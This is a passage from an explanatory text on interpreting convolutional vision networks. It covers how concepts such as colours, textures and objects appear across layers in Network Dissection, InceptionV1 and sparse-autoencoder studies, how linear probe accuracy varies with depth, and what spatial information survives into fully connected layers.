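| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
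| Automatic labels accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv1, 55 of the 57 interpretable units respond to colours or textures. The number of object units rises from 22 at conv2 to 109 at conv3, so the main change in this network comes in the middle. At conv5, 35 units still respond to colours or textures. These counts come from the human descriptions. The automatic labels show the same trend in AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and a 152-layer ResNet, with more object and scene detectors in the later layers of each.

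### How much of the gap comes from the vocabulary?

Raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's automatic labels at conv1 and 71% at conv5. They accepted 82% of the human descriptions at conv1, only 9 points fewer than at conv5. Most conv1 units therefore had a fitting description, but Network Dissection often failed to find it, so the low acceptance of its labels is weak evidence that early units have less definite meanings. Bau and colleagues explain that the colours and textures in Broden can describe only a minority of the conv1 units. None of Broden's six categories is for edges, lines or curves.

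A lack of words can't explain the whole gap. Among colour units, raters accepted 44% of the automatic labels at conv1 and 67% at conv5, although the same eleven colour names were available for both. Many conv1 units respond to a contrast between two colours, which no single name describes, and the overlap cut-off may have ruled out the right name for other units. The difference could also be partly due to chance, because conv5 has only 12 colour units.

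The number of interpretable units has a similar weakness, because a unit counts only if people can agree on a phrase for it. The number rises from 57 of 96 at conv1 (59%) to 194 of 256 at conv5 (76%), but Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising objects and parts than the shapes and textures of the lower layers. Some of the 39 conv1 units without a description may respond to something regular that is hard to put into words.

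Counting interpretable units also isn't the same as measuring what a layer encodes. Bau and colleagues showed this by applying a random rotation Q to the 256 channels of conv5, so that each new channel was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Yet the rotated layer holds exactly the same information, and a linear probe can read it just as well, because a probe with rotated weights gives the same result as before:

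(Qw) · (Qf(x)) = w · f(x)

After Zhou and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers, the network was almost as accurate with the rotation (51.7%) as without it (51.9%). A layer with few interpretable units can therefore still be a good place for a probe.

### More than edges: the first five layers of InceptionV1

The most detailed evidence about early layers comes from InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Researchers examined all 1,056 units in its first five layers by hand. For each unit, they looked at the images that activated it, its weights from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. They then grouped similar units into families. The table lists some typical families and the largest receptive field in each layer.

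| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Typical units |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | edges at one angle, contrasts between two colours |
| conv2d1 | 11×11 | edges regardless of exact position or of which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 19×19 | lines, corners, tiny curves, simple textures |
| mixed3a | 59×59 | curves, small circles, triangles, eyes, absence of colour, borders between fine and coarse texture |
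| mixed3b | 91×91 | object boundaries, spirals, parting fur, crude heads |

Units in the first two layers respond mainly to edges and colours. In the third, about a quarter of the units respond more strongly to a single long line than to a repeating edge pattern. Some units in mixed3a, called high-low frequency detectors, respond where fine texture meets coarse texture, as at the outline of a sharply focused object in front of a blurred background. Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine the outputs of these detectors with other cues, such as changes in colour, and respond largely regardless of the direction of the change.

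The weights show how the network builds such units. A circle detector in mixed3a, for example, has large positive weights for curve detectors placed around a ring, each with the right orientation for its position. Like the filter that recognised crosses in the four-image example, it responds to an arrangement of simpler features. The detector for black-and-white images instead responds when no colour units are active, because nearly all its large weights are negative and connect it to those units.

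The families are working categories made by a few people, who studied some units closely and others for only a few minutes. Many units in mixed3b fit no simple description because they respond partly to an animal's body part and partly to other things. The catalogue also shows the problem with Network Dissection's vocabulary. Many units in mixed3b that look like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes carry an automatic label for an object they are only weakly associated with. One is labelled "cat" but seems to respond to whiskers that point left.

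Labelling units one at a time has another limit. A single unit may respond to several unrelated things, and a feature may be spread over several units. One explanation is that networks represent more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. To separate such features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites the activations x at one position of a layer as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

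u = max(0, Wx + b),  x ≈ uV

Each row of V is a direction, and V can have many times more rows than the layer has channels. Each entry of u gives the strength of one direction. Training makes the weighted sum of directions match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all entries of u at zero. Each direction that remains active for some images is a candidate feature, and researchers inspect those images as they would for a unit.

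Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network's early layers. Curve detectors are among the network's best-studied units, but the family had gaps, and some of the directions the autoencoder found were curve detectors that filled them. Searching single units could not have found these, so even a careful catalogue of early units misses some of what these layers contain. A later study of the same network, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), gives examples of superposition across layers. When a feature is spread over several layers, examining only one of them reveals only part of it.

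### Are there object detectors in the late layers?

Zhou and colleagues' table lists 114 object units at conv5, almost half of the layer's units. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) doubted that such units should be called object detectors. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and recorded how 233 units at conv5, 2,738 at fc6 and 2,239 at fc7 responded to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly.

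An older test counts a unit as an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show the same kind of object. One unit at fc6 passes easily, since 59 of its top 60 images are of monarch butterflies. But 1,241 of the photographs were of monarchs. The unit responded less strongly to the other 1,182 and didn't respond at all to 72 of them.

Lowering the threshold catches more of the butterflies but also many other things. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximises

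informedness = recall + specificity − 1

where recall is the share of monarchs above the threshold and specificity the share of all other images below it. The butterfly unit reached 0.82, yet nearly all the images above its best threshold showed something else. For every unit they examined, at least 96% of the images above the best threshold were of other classes.

That figure looks bad largely because each class is rare. Monarchs make up less than 0.2% of the photographs. A unit that responded to 95% of them and to only 5% of everything else would be an impressive detector, but it would have about 1,200 hits and 36,000 false alarms, so 97% of the images above its threshold would be wrong. Another measure is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image from other classes. The best result in the network was 8%, again for monarchs. This measure is also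 harsh, because a single odd photograph among 720,000 can ruin the score. Still, the unit ranked at least one other photograph above 92% of the monarchs, so it isn't a reliable monarch detector.

Gale and colleagues also tested units that Network Dissection had identified as the best bus detectors in two versions of GoogLeNet and in VGG-16. Buses activated these units more than other images did on average, but for one unit, none of the top 60 images was a bus. Network Dissection measures whether a unit's strongest responses fall on bus pixels more than on others, while Gale and colleagues tested whether the unit can sort whole photographs by class. A unit that responds to large windows or flat metal sides could do reasonably well on the first test and fail the second.

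In a further experiment, they generated artificial images that strongly activate a given unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 4.3% of the conv5 units and 3.1% of the fc6 units, compared with 59.3% of the units in the output layer. The share of object units at AlexNet's conv5 is therefore between 4% and 45%, depending on the method. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the networks were trained on different images and generated images are harder to read than photographs. But the gap is large enough to show that a count of object detectors depends heavily on the definition.

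Late layers still contain information about objects. AlexNet computes its class scores as weighted sums of the fc7 activations, and it classified all 721,536 photographs in the study correctly. The information must be spread over many units, which a linear probe can combine as the last layer does. Gale and colleagues' results are therefore a reason not to label single units, but late layers can still be probed for concepts.

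Whether late units respond to objects also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNets trained without class labels, for instance to reorder shuffled pieces of an image or to add colour to grey photographs. At conv5, these networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The network that worked from grey photographs had almost no units for colour. A late layer can consist mostly of what researchers call low-level features if the task requires nothing more.

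### Concepts found without labels

Network Dissection can find only concepts that are on its list. Other methods look for structure in the activations first and name it afterwards. *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2022) treats the activations at each grid position as a separate vector. It expresses each vector as a combination of a few others, groups vectors that depend on each other in this way, and defines a concept as the directions along which a group varies. Since each vector belongs to a position, researchers can then map where in an image the concept appears.

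One comparison of the last two of ResNet-50's four stages used photographs of police vans. The concepts from the third stage corresponded to specific parts of the van, such as its body, emergency lights and tyres. Those from the last stage were broader. One covered the whole upper half of the van, including the windows, as well as buildings behind it.

This fits the idea that concepts become more abstract with depth, but Vielhaben and colleagues point out a simpler explanation for part of the difference. The last stage has a 7×7 grid and the third a 14×14 grid, so each position in the last stage stands for a square 32 pixels wide instead of 16, and small parts blur together. The comparison also covers only one class, with the number of concepts fixed at five. In VGG-16, the emergency lights didn't show up as a concept until the researchers allowed more than five, so a concept that seems to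 be missing from a layer may only have merged with another.

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, used sparse autoencoders to compare depths on a larger scale. Their network was a version of DenseNet-121, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. They modified its layers so they could trace every concept back to the pixels exactly, without the approximations of Zeiler and Fergus's method. The earliest layer they studied comes after 39 of the network's 120 convolutions, so their "early" concepts aren't from the first layers.

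At that depth, the examples they show include red dots, curves, tiles and green backgrounds, but also the legs of small animals. From the final layer they show baby faces, shorelines, arches and ping-pong balls, and also red surfaces. The general direction is from simple to complex, with exceptions at both ends. These are selected examples, but Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also measured how widely different classes share each concept:

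H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of the concept's total activation that comes from images of class l. H is 0 if all of the activation comes from a single class and about 6.9 if it is spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Among the layers compared, the earlier ones had a larger share of concepts with high H. Some concepts, such as "fur" and "white shirt", were shared by many classes, while others were more specific, such as "fox head", which responded mostly to two classes. Even the late layers had both kinds.

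Thirty-eight volunteers also rated how interpretable the concepts were on a five-point scale. At both depths, they rated the autoencoder's concepts much higher than single channels of the network. Highlighting the pixels responsible for a concept helped most in the early layer, where it raised ratings by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for one concept, upward-facing curves. A photograph that contains a curve contains many other things too, and without highlighting, people can't tell which of them matters. Early concepts can therefore look less meaningful than they are because of how a study displays them.

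Each layer of a vision transformer can combine information from the entire image, so small receptive fields don't limit its early layers to detecting simple things. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) labelled the units of four such networks with a program that matches the images that activate a unit to common English words. In all four, colours were the largest category in the first layer, textures and materials were most prominent in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated towards the end. In one network, 19 first-layer units were labelled "green". A ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with more textures in its middle layers. The order from simple to complex therefore can't be due to receptive fields alone. The details are less certain, because the study kept only the better-matching labels, which covered about 320 of the 768 units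 in each transformer layer, and everyday English has few words for the curves and texture borders that people found when they examined InceptionV1 by hand.

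## At what depth can a probe read a concept?

A linear probe combines all the units of a layer, so it can detect a concept that no single unit detects reliably. Training the same kind of probe at successive layers gives a depth profile, which shows where a concept becomes linearly readable and whether it stays that way. Some profiles rise to the end of the network, some are nearly flat, and a few peak early or in the middle. The shape depends largely on how the concept relates to the classes the network learned to distinguish.

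### Class labels and concepts made from them

Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict a network's own classes and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. The network's final step is linear, so the classes must be close to linearly separable in the penultimate layer, but nothing requires earlier layers to separate them. Alain and Bengio therefore regard the steady improvement as a side effect of the requirement on the penultimate layer.

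Kim and colleagues found a similar rise in accuracy with depth for people and objects that weren't among the network's classes, but not for colours, which were readable at every depth. They treat these accuracies as a lower bound, because a probe's failure doesn't show that the concept is absent. They published the accuracies as a chart, so the direction of the trend is clearer than its size.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* reports how accurately probes detected "snake" at different depths of ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network. The researchers trained copies of the network on a tenth of ImageNet, and these classified about 45% of new photographs correctly. For the probes, the researchers combined images from ImageNet's 17 snake classes with an equal number of other photographs, which gave 4,374 images for training and 170 for testing. Averaged over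 five networks, the probe could not detect snakes near the start of the network, and its accuracy rose all the way through.

The researchers also estimated how much each of the network's own training photographs contributed to the probe's predictions. At the end of the first stage, the most influential photographs showed textures common on snakes. In deeper layers, they showed whole snakes. So a probe labelled "snake" seems to detect different things at different depths, and its accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which. When the researchers deleted the 10,000 most influential photographs, about 8% of the training set, and retrained the networks, the concept appeared at the same depth.

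"Snake" has an advantage in late layers because the network learned to recognise each of the 17 snake classes. If training made all photographs of one class produce nearly the same activations in the penultimate layer, that layer would contain 1,000 tight clusters, and a probe for "snake" would only have to separate 17 of them from the other 983. In a space with at least 999 dimensions, a linear probe can separate any group of 1,000 points in general position from the rest, for the same reason that it can fit meaningless labels. ResNet-50's penultimate layer has 2,048 dimensions, so a probe there could read "class whose name begins with S" as well as it could read "snake". ResNet-18's penultimate layer has only 512, but by Cover's counting theorem a probe could still separate about 79% of all possible groupings.

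Real clusters are much looser than this, especially in a network that misclassifies more than half of its test images. Even so, a probe can succeed on a concept made up of several classes even if the network represents nothing those classes have in common. A good comparison would be a probe for 17 random classes. If "snake" is much easier to read than the random group, the layer probably represents something the snake classes share.

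### Concepts that peak early or in the middle

The same study also probed for a concept that isn't tied to any class, the boundary between fine and coarse texture that InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors respond to. As examples, the researchers used the ImageNet photographs that activated those detectors most strongly, with 362 images for training and 20 for testing. In ResNet-18, the probes were most accurate in the middle of the network and noticeably worse at both ends, with a decline after the third of the four stages. The researchers attribute the decline to later layers merging this cue into features more closely related to the classes.

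They also checked whether the probes were merely detecting boundaries of any kind. New probes distinguished high-low frequency images from images of ordinary boundaries and curves with roughly 75 to 90% accuracy, and did best in the second stage. The original probes could therefore have used more than the presence of an edge.

With only 20 test images, however, each image changes the measured accuracy by 5 percentage points. If a probe's true accuracy is 80%, chance alone will typically shift the measured value by about 9 points. For "snake", with 170 test images, the typical shift is about 3 points. Averaging over five networks doesn't remove this error, because a few untypical test images would affect all of them. The peak is more believable than it would be from these measurements alone, because the detectors themselves are in the middle layers of Inception networks, not the earliest or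 latest ones.

A late layer can also stop distinguishing objects if the task doesn't require it. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, examined the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. They used existing probes for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" and looked at the photographs with the highest scores. All three probes responded to dirt fields, such as a horse racing track, and some photographs were among the top results for more than one animal. The researchers conclude that the network had merged the animals into one broader concept, because the kind of animal didn't matter for naming the scene. This evidence is suggestive at best, since they looked at only a handful of images per concept. Still, probing late layers for objects is probably only a good rule when the network's classes depend on those objects. An ImageNet network, for example,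 is trained to distinguish elephants from other animals because ImageNet has classes for them.

Colours and textures can be readable very early. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained Inception v3 to sort 5,640 photographs of textures into 47 categories. Their concepts were measurements instead of yes-or-no labels, for example the share of blue pixels in an image. The probe was a linear regression, which predicts the measurement as w · f(x) + b. They rated it by

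R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean. They tested eleven measures of colour and six of texture at mixed0, the first of the network's eleven Inception modules, and the concepts became easier to read during training.

Graziani and colleagues also trained a network on the same photographs with randomly assigned categories, which it could only memorise. Nine of the 17 measures, including the shares of green, blue and yellow, were about as readable at mixed0 as in the normal network. Orange, red and most of the texture measures were less readable. A colour can therefore be readable in an early layer even when the network is learning a meaningless task, so being able to read it there is weak evidence that the classes depend on it.

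Texture measures illustrate why the first few layers can help. One common measure of contrast is the average squared difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A weighted sum of pixels can't compute this, because the positive and negative differences cancel. But two opposite edge filters, each followed by the step that sets negative values to zero, give the size of the difference:

|a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

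The average of these values over the image increases with contrast, so a linear probe can estimate contrast after a single convolutional layer.

Graziani and colleagues found that a digit's area, perimeter and elongation were all easiest to read in the first of six hidden layers in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. The area of a white digit on a black background is close to the sum of its pixel values, so later layers add little and can only make it harder to read.

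That result doesn't transfer directly to medical images, although Graziani and colleagues had earlier used regression probes on images of tissue. To measure the size of cell nuclei, a network first has to distinguish them from everything else that is dark or round. The best layer for nucleus size could therefore be much later than the best layer for digit area. Average colour or contrast across a whole scan depends more directly on the pixels and is more likely to be readable in early layers.

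The same distinction applies to watermarks and other artefacts. A watermark that has the same position, size and brightness in every image adds a fixed pattern to the pixel values. A linear probe can detect it in the raw image by using that pattern as its weights, provided the background doesn't vary too much at that spot. If the watermark moves, rotates or changes size between images, no fixed set of pixel weights will match it, and the network has to combine edges into letters or shapes before a linear probe can detect it.

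### When a linear probe misses a caption

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tested an artefact whose position varied between images. They added the word "dog" to photographs of dogs and "cat" to photographs of cats, with random rotation and size, and trained an AlexNet to classify the two animals. Because the caption always matched the animal, the network could use either one to classify the image. They then checked whether the network's third layer encoded the "cat" caption.

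To find out, they split the network after the third layer and froze the first part. They copied the second part, with its two remaining convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and retrained the copy to detect the caption, starting from the network's own weights. To make examples of the caption, they shuffled the pixels of photographs so that nothing of the animal remained, then added the caption. They also trained an ordinary linear classifier on the same layer for comparison.

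Next, they ran a set of unlabelled images through the original network and each caption detector. They scored how consistently the two outputs followed rules such as "if the cat caption is present, the answer isn't dog". A score of 1 means no image breaks the rule, and unrelated outputs would score 0.5. They tested four rules relating the cat caption to the class "dog". Two of these were always true in the training data: images with the caption aren't dogs, and images without it are. With the retrained layers as the detector, these two rules scored 0.78 and 0.89. With the linear classifier, all four rules had similar scores, so the relationship wasn't visible in them.

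The third layer contains information about the caption despite the linear result, since the retrained layers could detect the caption from the same activations. As in the example with the four tiny images, the information isn't in a form that one weighted sum can detect.

The experiment has two limits. The scores measure how the detected caption relates to the class, not how often each detector was right, so they show only indirectly that the linear classifier failed. The retrained layers also contain most of AlexNet's weights, so they could have learned to read captions during retraining. Their success shows that information about the caption reached the third layer, as it would in almost any network, but not that the original network used it.

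Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's approach is more informative when it fails to detect a concept. They argue that if the later part of the network can't detect a concept even after retraining, the concept can't have influenced the network's answer through that layer. This is a reasonable test if there were enough examples and the retraining found good weights. A linear probe's failure can't support the same conclusion, because the network isn't limited to a linear rule after the third layer.

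Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023) made a similar comparison in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, using a speech model with 24 transformer layers. The linear probe recognised spoken words best from the middle layers. At the depths they compared, retraining the remaining layers extracted more information than the linear probe did. Information can't increase with depth, so the probe's improvement towards the middle layers must mean that the information becomes easier to read. The results come from sound and a different type of network, but the same reasoning applies to a convolutional one.

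### What to compare a probe's accuracy with

A probe accuracy of 80% at some layer means little on its own. The researcher also needs to know how accurate the probe would have been with different images, with meaningless labels, on an untrained network, and without a network.

A probe must first be tested on held-out images, which it didn't see in training. Small concept sets make this difficult. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used 30 images from a search engine. Adding 30 random images and making the test set one third the size of the training set would leave only 15 images for the test. Held-out images from the same collection can also make a probe look better than it is. In the snake experiment, the researchers first tried the Broden collection, but probes trained on it did poorly on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

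The images must be new to the probe, but it may not matter whether the network has seen them before. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) varied the share of a probe's training images that the network had already seen in its own training. For networks that recognised traffic signs and drawings of trains, this share had no significant effect on accuracy for new images. Across eight networks, probes trained on 250 images reached on average 97.3% of their best measured accuracy. Wrong labels had a larger effect. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 9.3% of its value. In a widely used set of bird photographs, 18.2% of the labels the researchers checked were wrong, and training with these errors lowered accuracy by 13.1%, probably because most of them went in the same direction. Two profiles are therefore hard to compare if one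 concept has much cleaner labels than the other.

A second check is to train the probe on shuffled labels. It may fit them perfectly on the training images, but on held-out images it should do no better than chance. If it does better, something has leaked from the training set to the test set, such as near-identical photographs in both.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) includes this kind of check in one of the most thorough sets of depth profiles. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its network is a ResNet that takes the board as an 8×8 grid, much as an image network takes pixels. McGrath and colleagues probed 20 layers for well over a hundred chess concepts, at many points during training. For concepts with numerical values, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on 30,000,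 after removing duplicates. As a control, they replaced the concept's values with random numbers.

A third comparison is with an untrained network, which has the same architecture but random weights. It measures what the architecture provides without any learning. Random filters preserve much of the image, and they can even help a probe by giving it more values to combine. In AlphaZero, the input has 7,616 values and each layer has 16,384, so a probe on a layer has more than twice as many weights as one on the raw board. McGrath and colleagues' profiles begin early in training, when the network has learned little. Many concepts became more readable from around step 32,000 of the million training steps. The number of values can't explain this change, because it stayed the same.

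The untrained network is a useful baseline only if the probe works properly on it. Graziani and colleagues reported mean squared errors at mixed0 for images that they hadn't used to fit the probes:

| Network | Share of cyan | Share of orange | Texture: energy | Texture: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Trained on random categories | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
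| Trained normally | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |

A share of pixels lies between 0 and 1, so a probe that ignored the network and always answered 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25. The untrained network's error of 200,000 therefore means that the regression itself broke down, perhaps because nothing limited the size of its weights. This error doesn't show that the untrained network had lost the colours. If the researchers didn't rescale the shares, even the normal network's error of 0.21 for orange is unimpressive. A probe with a penalty on large weights, like the one McGrath and colleagues used, would have given a fairer baseline.

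The last comparison is a linear probe on the raw input. In AlphaZero, the number of pieces on the board is readable from the input and from every layer, so its flat profile says nothing about what the network computes. Each player's material advantage, a difference between piece counts, became readable only after training. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well a linear model could predict their concepts from the raw images:

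| Images | Examples of concepts | Accuracy from raw images |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | red background, triangular shape | 84% |
| Birds | yellow belly, hooked bill | 63% |
| Everyday objects, for a scene network | cat, aeroplane | 63% |
| ImageNet photographs | furry, striped, green | 59% |
| Clothes | hooded, strapless | 58% |
| Drawings of trains | long wagon, open roof | 52% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy when half the images show the concept. A probe with 80% accuracy would be a clear advance for the train drawings. For the traffic signs, it would be less accurate than classifying the images without the network, because the signs fill most of the picture and have only a few colours and shapes.

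The figures for birds also show that a concept isn't simple just because its name includes a colour. To detect "yellow belly", the network has to find the belly, because a picture of a grey bird among yellow flowers can contain as much yellow as one of a yellow bird on a branch. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues probed only the last of the four stages in their ResNets because the earlier ones didn't seem to capture such concepts. Kim and colleagues' colour concepts, by contrast, involved only colour.

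### Why layer numbers don't match across networks

In a ResNet, a flat profile can arise without any further computation. Each block adds its output F(x) to its input x, so a probe with weights w gives

w · y = w · x + w · F(x)

If the block adds little along the direction w, the second term is small and a probe that worked before the block still works after it. AlphaZero's network also sets negative sums to zero, but this leaves all other sums unchanged. A concept that a probe can read at ten successive blocks may therefore have been computed once and carried along. To see what a block contributes, a researcher can probe F(x) before the network adds the input back.

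The earliest point in the snake profile was the second convolution inside ResNet-18's first block, before the skip connection's addition, while the points at the ends of stages came after it. So part of the rise between the first two points could come from the information that the skip connection restores.

Information can become unreadable in later layers even when a network has skip connections. In the fully trained AlphaZero, several concepts, including threats and the balance of material, were most readable in an early layer, and their readability then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate results, then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. They warn that a researcher who examined only the last layer would miss these concepts.

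Another problem is that one layer can cover much more of the image in one network than in another. The receptive-field formula gives these widths for a standard ResNet-18:

| Point in ResNet-18 | Convolutions so far | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Second convolution of the first block | 3 | 27×27 |
| End of stage 1 | 5 | 43×43 |
| End of stage 2 | 9 | 99×99 |
| End of stage 3 | 13 | 211×211 |
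| End of stage 4 | 17 | 435×435 |

InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors are in mixed3a, its first module, where the receptive field is 59 pixels wide. ResNet-18 reaches that width at its seventh convolution, in stage 2, and VGG-16 at its eighth, in the fourth block. In receptive field width, InceptionV1's first module thus corresponds to the middle of the other two networks, so finding the detectors there is consistent with the probes in ResNet-18 doing best further along.

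Input size also affects the depth at which a probe can read a concept. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, ResNet-18's receptive field doesn't cover the full width until stage 4. On an image 32 pixels wide, the receptive field of a unit in the middle of the grid covers the whole image by the end of stage 1, so the remaining twelve convolutions can't bring in any more of it. Accuracy should therefore level off earlier on small images, and a profile measured on them is a poor guide to the best layer for large photographs, even in the same architecture.

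A concept can keep becoming more readable even after the layers cover the whole input. On a chessboard, information from one corner has to travel seven squares to reach the opposite one. Each 3×3 convolution moves it by one square, and AlphaZero's layers generally contain two convolutions, so the crossing takes about four of its 20 layers. McGrath and colleagues found that concepts such as check and the capture of a queen became more readable over the first layers, partly because distant captures can't be detected until the information has crossed the board. But the readability of a threatened checkmate increased throughout the network. A complex concept may need later layers to keep combining features that earlier layers have computed.

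Probe accuracy can differ even between networks of equal depth, depending on their width. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained wider and narrower versions of their traffic-sign and train networks that classified about equally well. The probes' accuracy rose by 1.8% on average in the largest versions and fell by 3.9% in the smaller ones. The researchers suspect that a small network has to compress its information, which makes each concept harder to read.

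A profile can also level off simply because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Choi and colleagues recommend using the probe's log loss, which takes its confidence into account. If p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer, then

I(C; Y) ≥ H(C) − average of (−log₂ p)

where C is the concept label, Y the layer's activations, and H(C) the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, which is 1 bit when half the images show the concept. Suppose that probes at two layers are right about every test image, but one always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.95. Both have an accuracy of 100%. The first has extracted only 0.26 bits of information about the concept, and the second 0.93 bits, so the concept is still becoming much easier to read where the accuracy curve is flat.

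## What is lost between the convolutional and the fully connected layers?

Concepts tied to a network's classes are usually easiest to read near the output, yet many researchers stop probing at the last convolutional layer. Up to that point, each activation belongs to a channel and a position, so a researcher can tell both what the network detected and where. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer, fc6, combines all the positions, so activations from there on don't belong to particular parts of the image. They can still contain information about position, and several experiments have measured how much.

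### From a grid to a list of numbers

Each neuron in fc6 takes a weighted sum over the whole of pool5:

n = max(0, Σ_k Σ_p u_k(p) A_k(p) + c)

Here A_k(p) is the value of channel k at position p of the 7×7 grid, u_k(p) is the neuron's weight for that value, and c is a constant. A wheel at the bottom left or a patch of fur at the top can give the neuron a high value, and the value alone doesn't show which one did. *Persistent Evidence of Local Image Properties in Generic ConvNets* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a merging of "what" and "where".

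Merged information may still be recoverable from several neurons together. Suppose a layer has one channel, which detects stripes, and two positions, with values a_L on the left and a_R on the right. Two neurons in the next layer combine them:

n1 = a_L + 2a_R

n2 = 2a_L + a_R

Each neuron responds to both sides, but n1 − n2 = a_R − a_L, so a linear probe with weights 1 and −1 is positive when the stripes are on the right and negative when they are on the left. Global average pooling keeps only (a_L + a_R)/2, which is the same in both cases.

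fc6 can't preserve all the information in pool5, because it has only 4,096 neurons for 25,088 inputs. At least 20,992 independent directions of change in pool5 have no effect on any fc6 neuron. This matters only to the extent that real photographs differ along those directions. In a ResNet-50, average pooling reduces the 49 values in each channel to one, whatever the photograph.

Researchers usually probe the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues argued in *Grad-CAM* (2016) that later layers represent more complex things, but that fully connected layers lose spatial information. They therefore chose the last convolutional layer, where they hoped to find "the best compromise between high-level semantics and detailed spatial information".

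They used that layer to show which parts of an image support a class. Their method computes how much the class score would change with each value in a feature map, averages these rates over all positions, and uses the average α_k as the weight of channel k. The result is a heat map with the same grid as the layer:

L(p) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(p))

For VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest area of the heatmap and compared it with the object's true position. The network named the right class for 69.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs. The class and the box were both right for 43.5%, so the box was good enough in about five in eight of the correctly classified photographs.

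When Selvaraju and colleagues took heat maps from shallower layers of ResNets, the maps became much less specific to the class. This supports the claim that deeper layers capture more high-level meaning, at least for objects that are also classes. How much spatial detail the last convolutional layer keeps depends on the network. Vielhaben and colleagues found that small parts of police vans blurred together in ResNet-50's coarse last grid, so the best compromise between meaning and detail may come at an earlier layer for such concepts.

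### Predicting positions from fc6

Razavian and colleagues tested whether position can be recovered from fc6 of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They froze the network and fitted linear regressions to the layer's 4,096 activations, with a penalty on large weights. For the corner of an eye, for example, one regression predicted the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. The network had not been trained to keep these coordinates.

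The regressions located points on faces far better than regressions on the raw pixels, and about as well as some specialised methods of the time. Razavian and colleagues estimate that pooling and large filter steps in AlexNet's first two layers reduce precision by about 10 pixels. They got better results by cropping the image around the predicted points and running the crop through the network again, so fc6 seems to keep only rough positions.

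The fc6 regressions also predicted keypoints, such as the tip of a wing, on 20 kinds of object. A prediction counted as correct if its error was at most a tenth of the longer side of the object's bounding box. On average, the regressions were right for 27.8% of keypoints, compared with 33.3% for an earlier method that searched through conv5 activations. The regressions did better than the earlier method for cars, chairs, dogs, plants and televisions.

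Some of this success may come from the regressions learning where a keypoint usually is, without finding it in the image. On aeroplanes, the fc6 regressions were right for only 21.3% of keypoints, compared with 17.9% for an older method based on hand-designed features and 33.5% for that method with prior knowledge of the keypoints added. The evidence from faces is stronger, because regressions on raw pixels could also learn typical positions but still did much worse.

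Outlines survived less well. Razavian and colleagues trained a separate regression for each of 21 categories (20 kinds of object and the background) at each point of a 30×30 grid, 18,900 in all. The average precision was 20.7%, compared with 47.5% for the best method of the time. Precision was 44% for people and 40% for cats but almost zero for bicycles and chairs, which have thin parts.

Colours were also partly recoverable. Regressions for every pixel of a 46×46 version of the image had an average error of 0.12, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't compare this with always predicting the average image, so the figure is hard to judge, though the example images show recognisable layouts.

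### Reconstructing the image

Another way to find out what a layer keeps is to reconstruct the photograph from its activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, recorded the activations Φ₀ of a photograph at one layer of an AlexNet-type network. They then searched for an image x that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + R(x)

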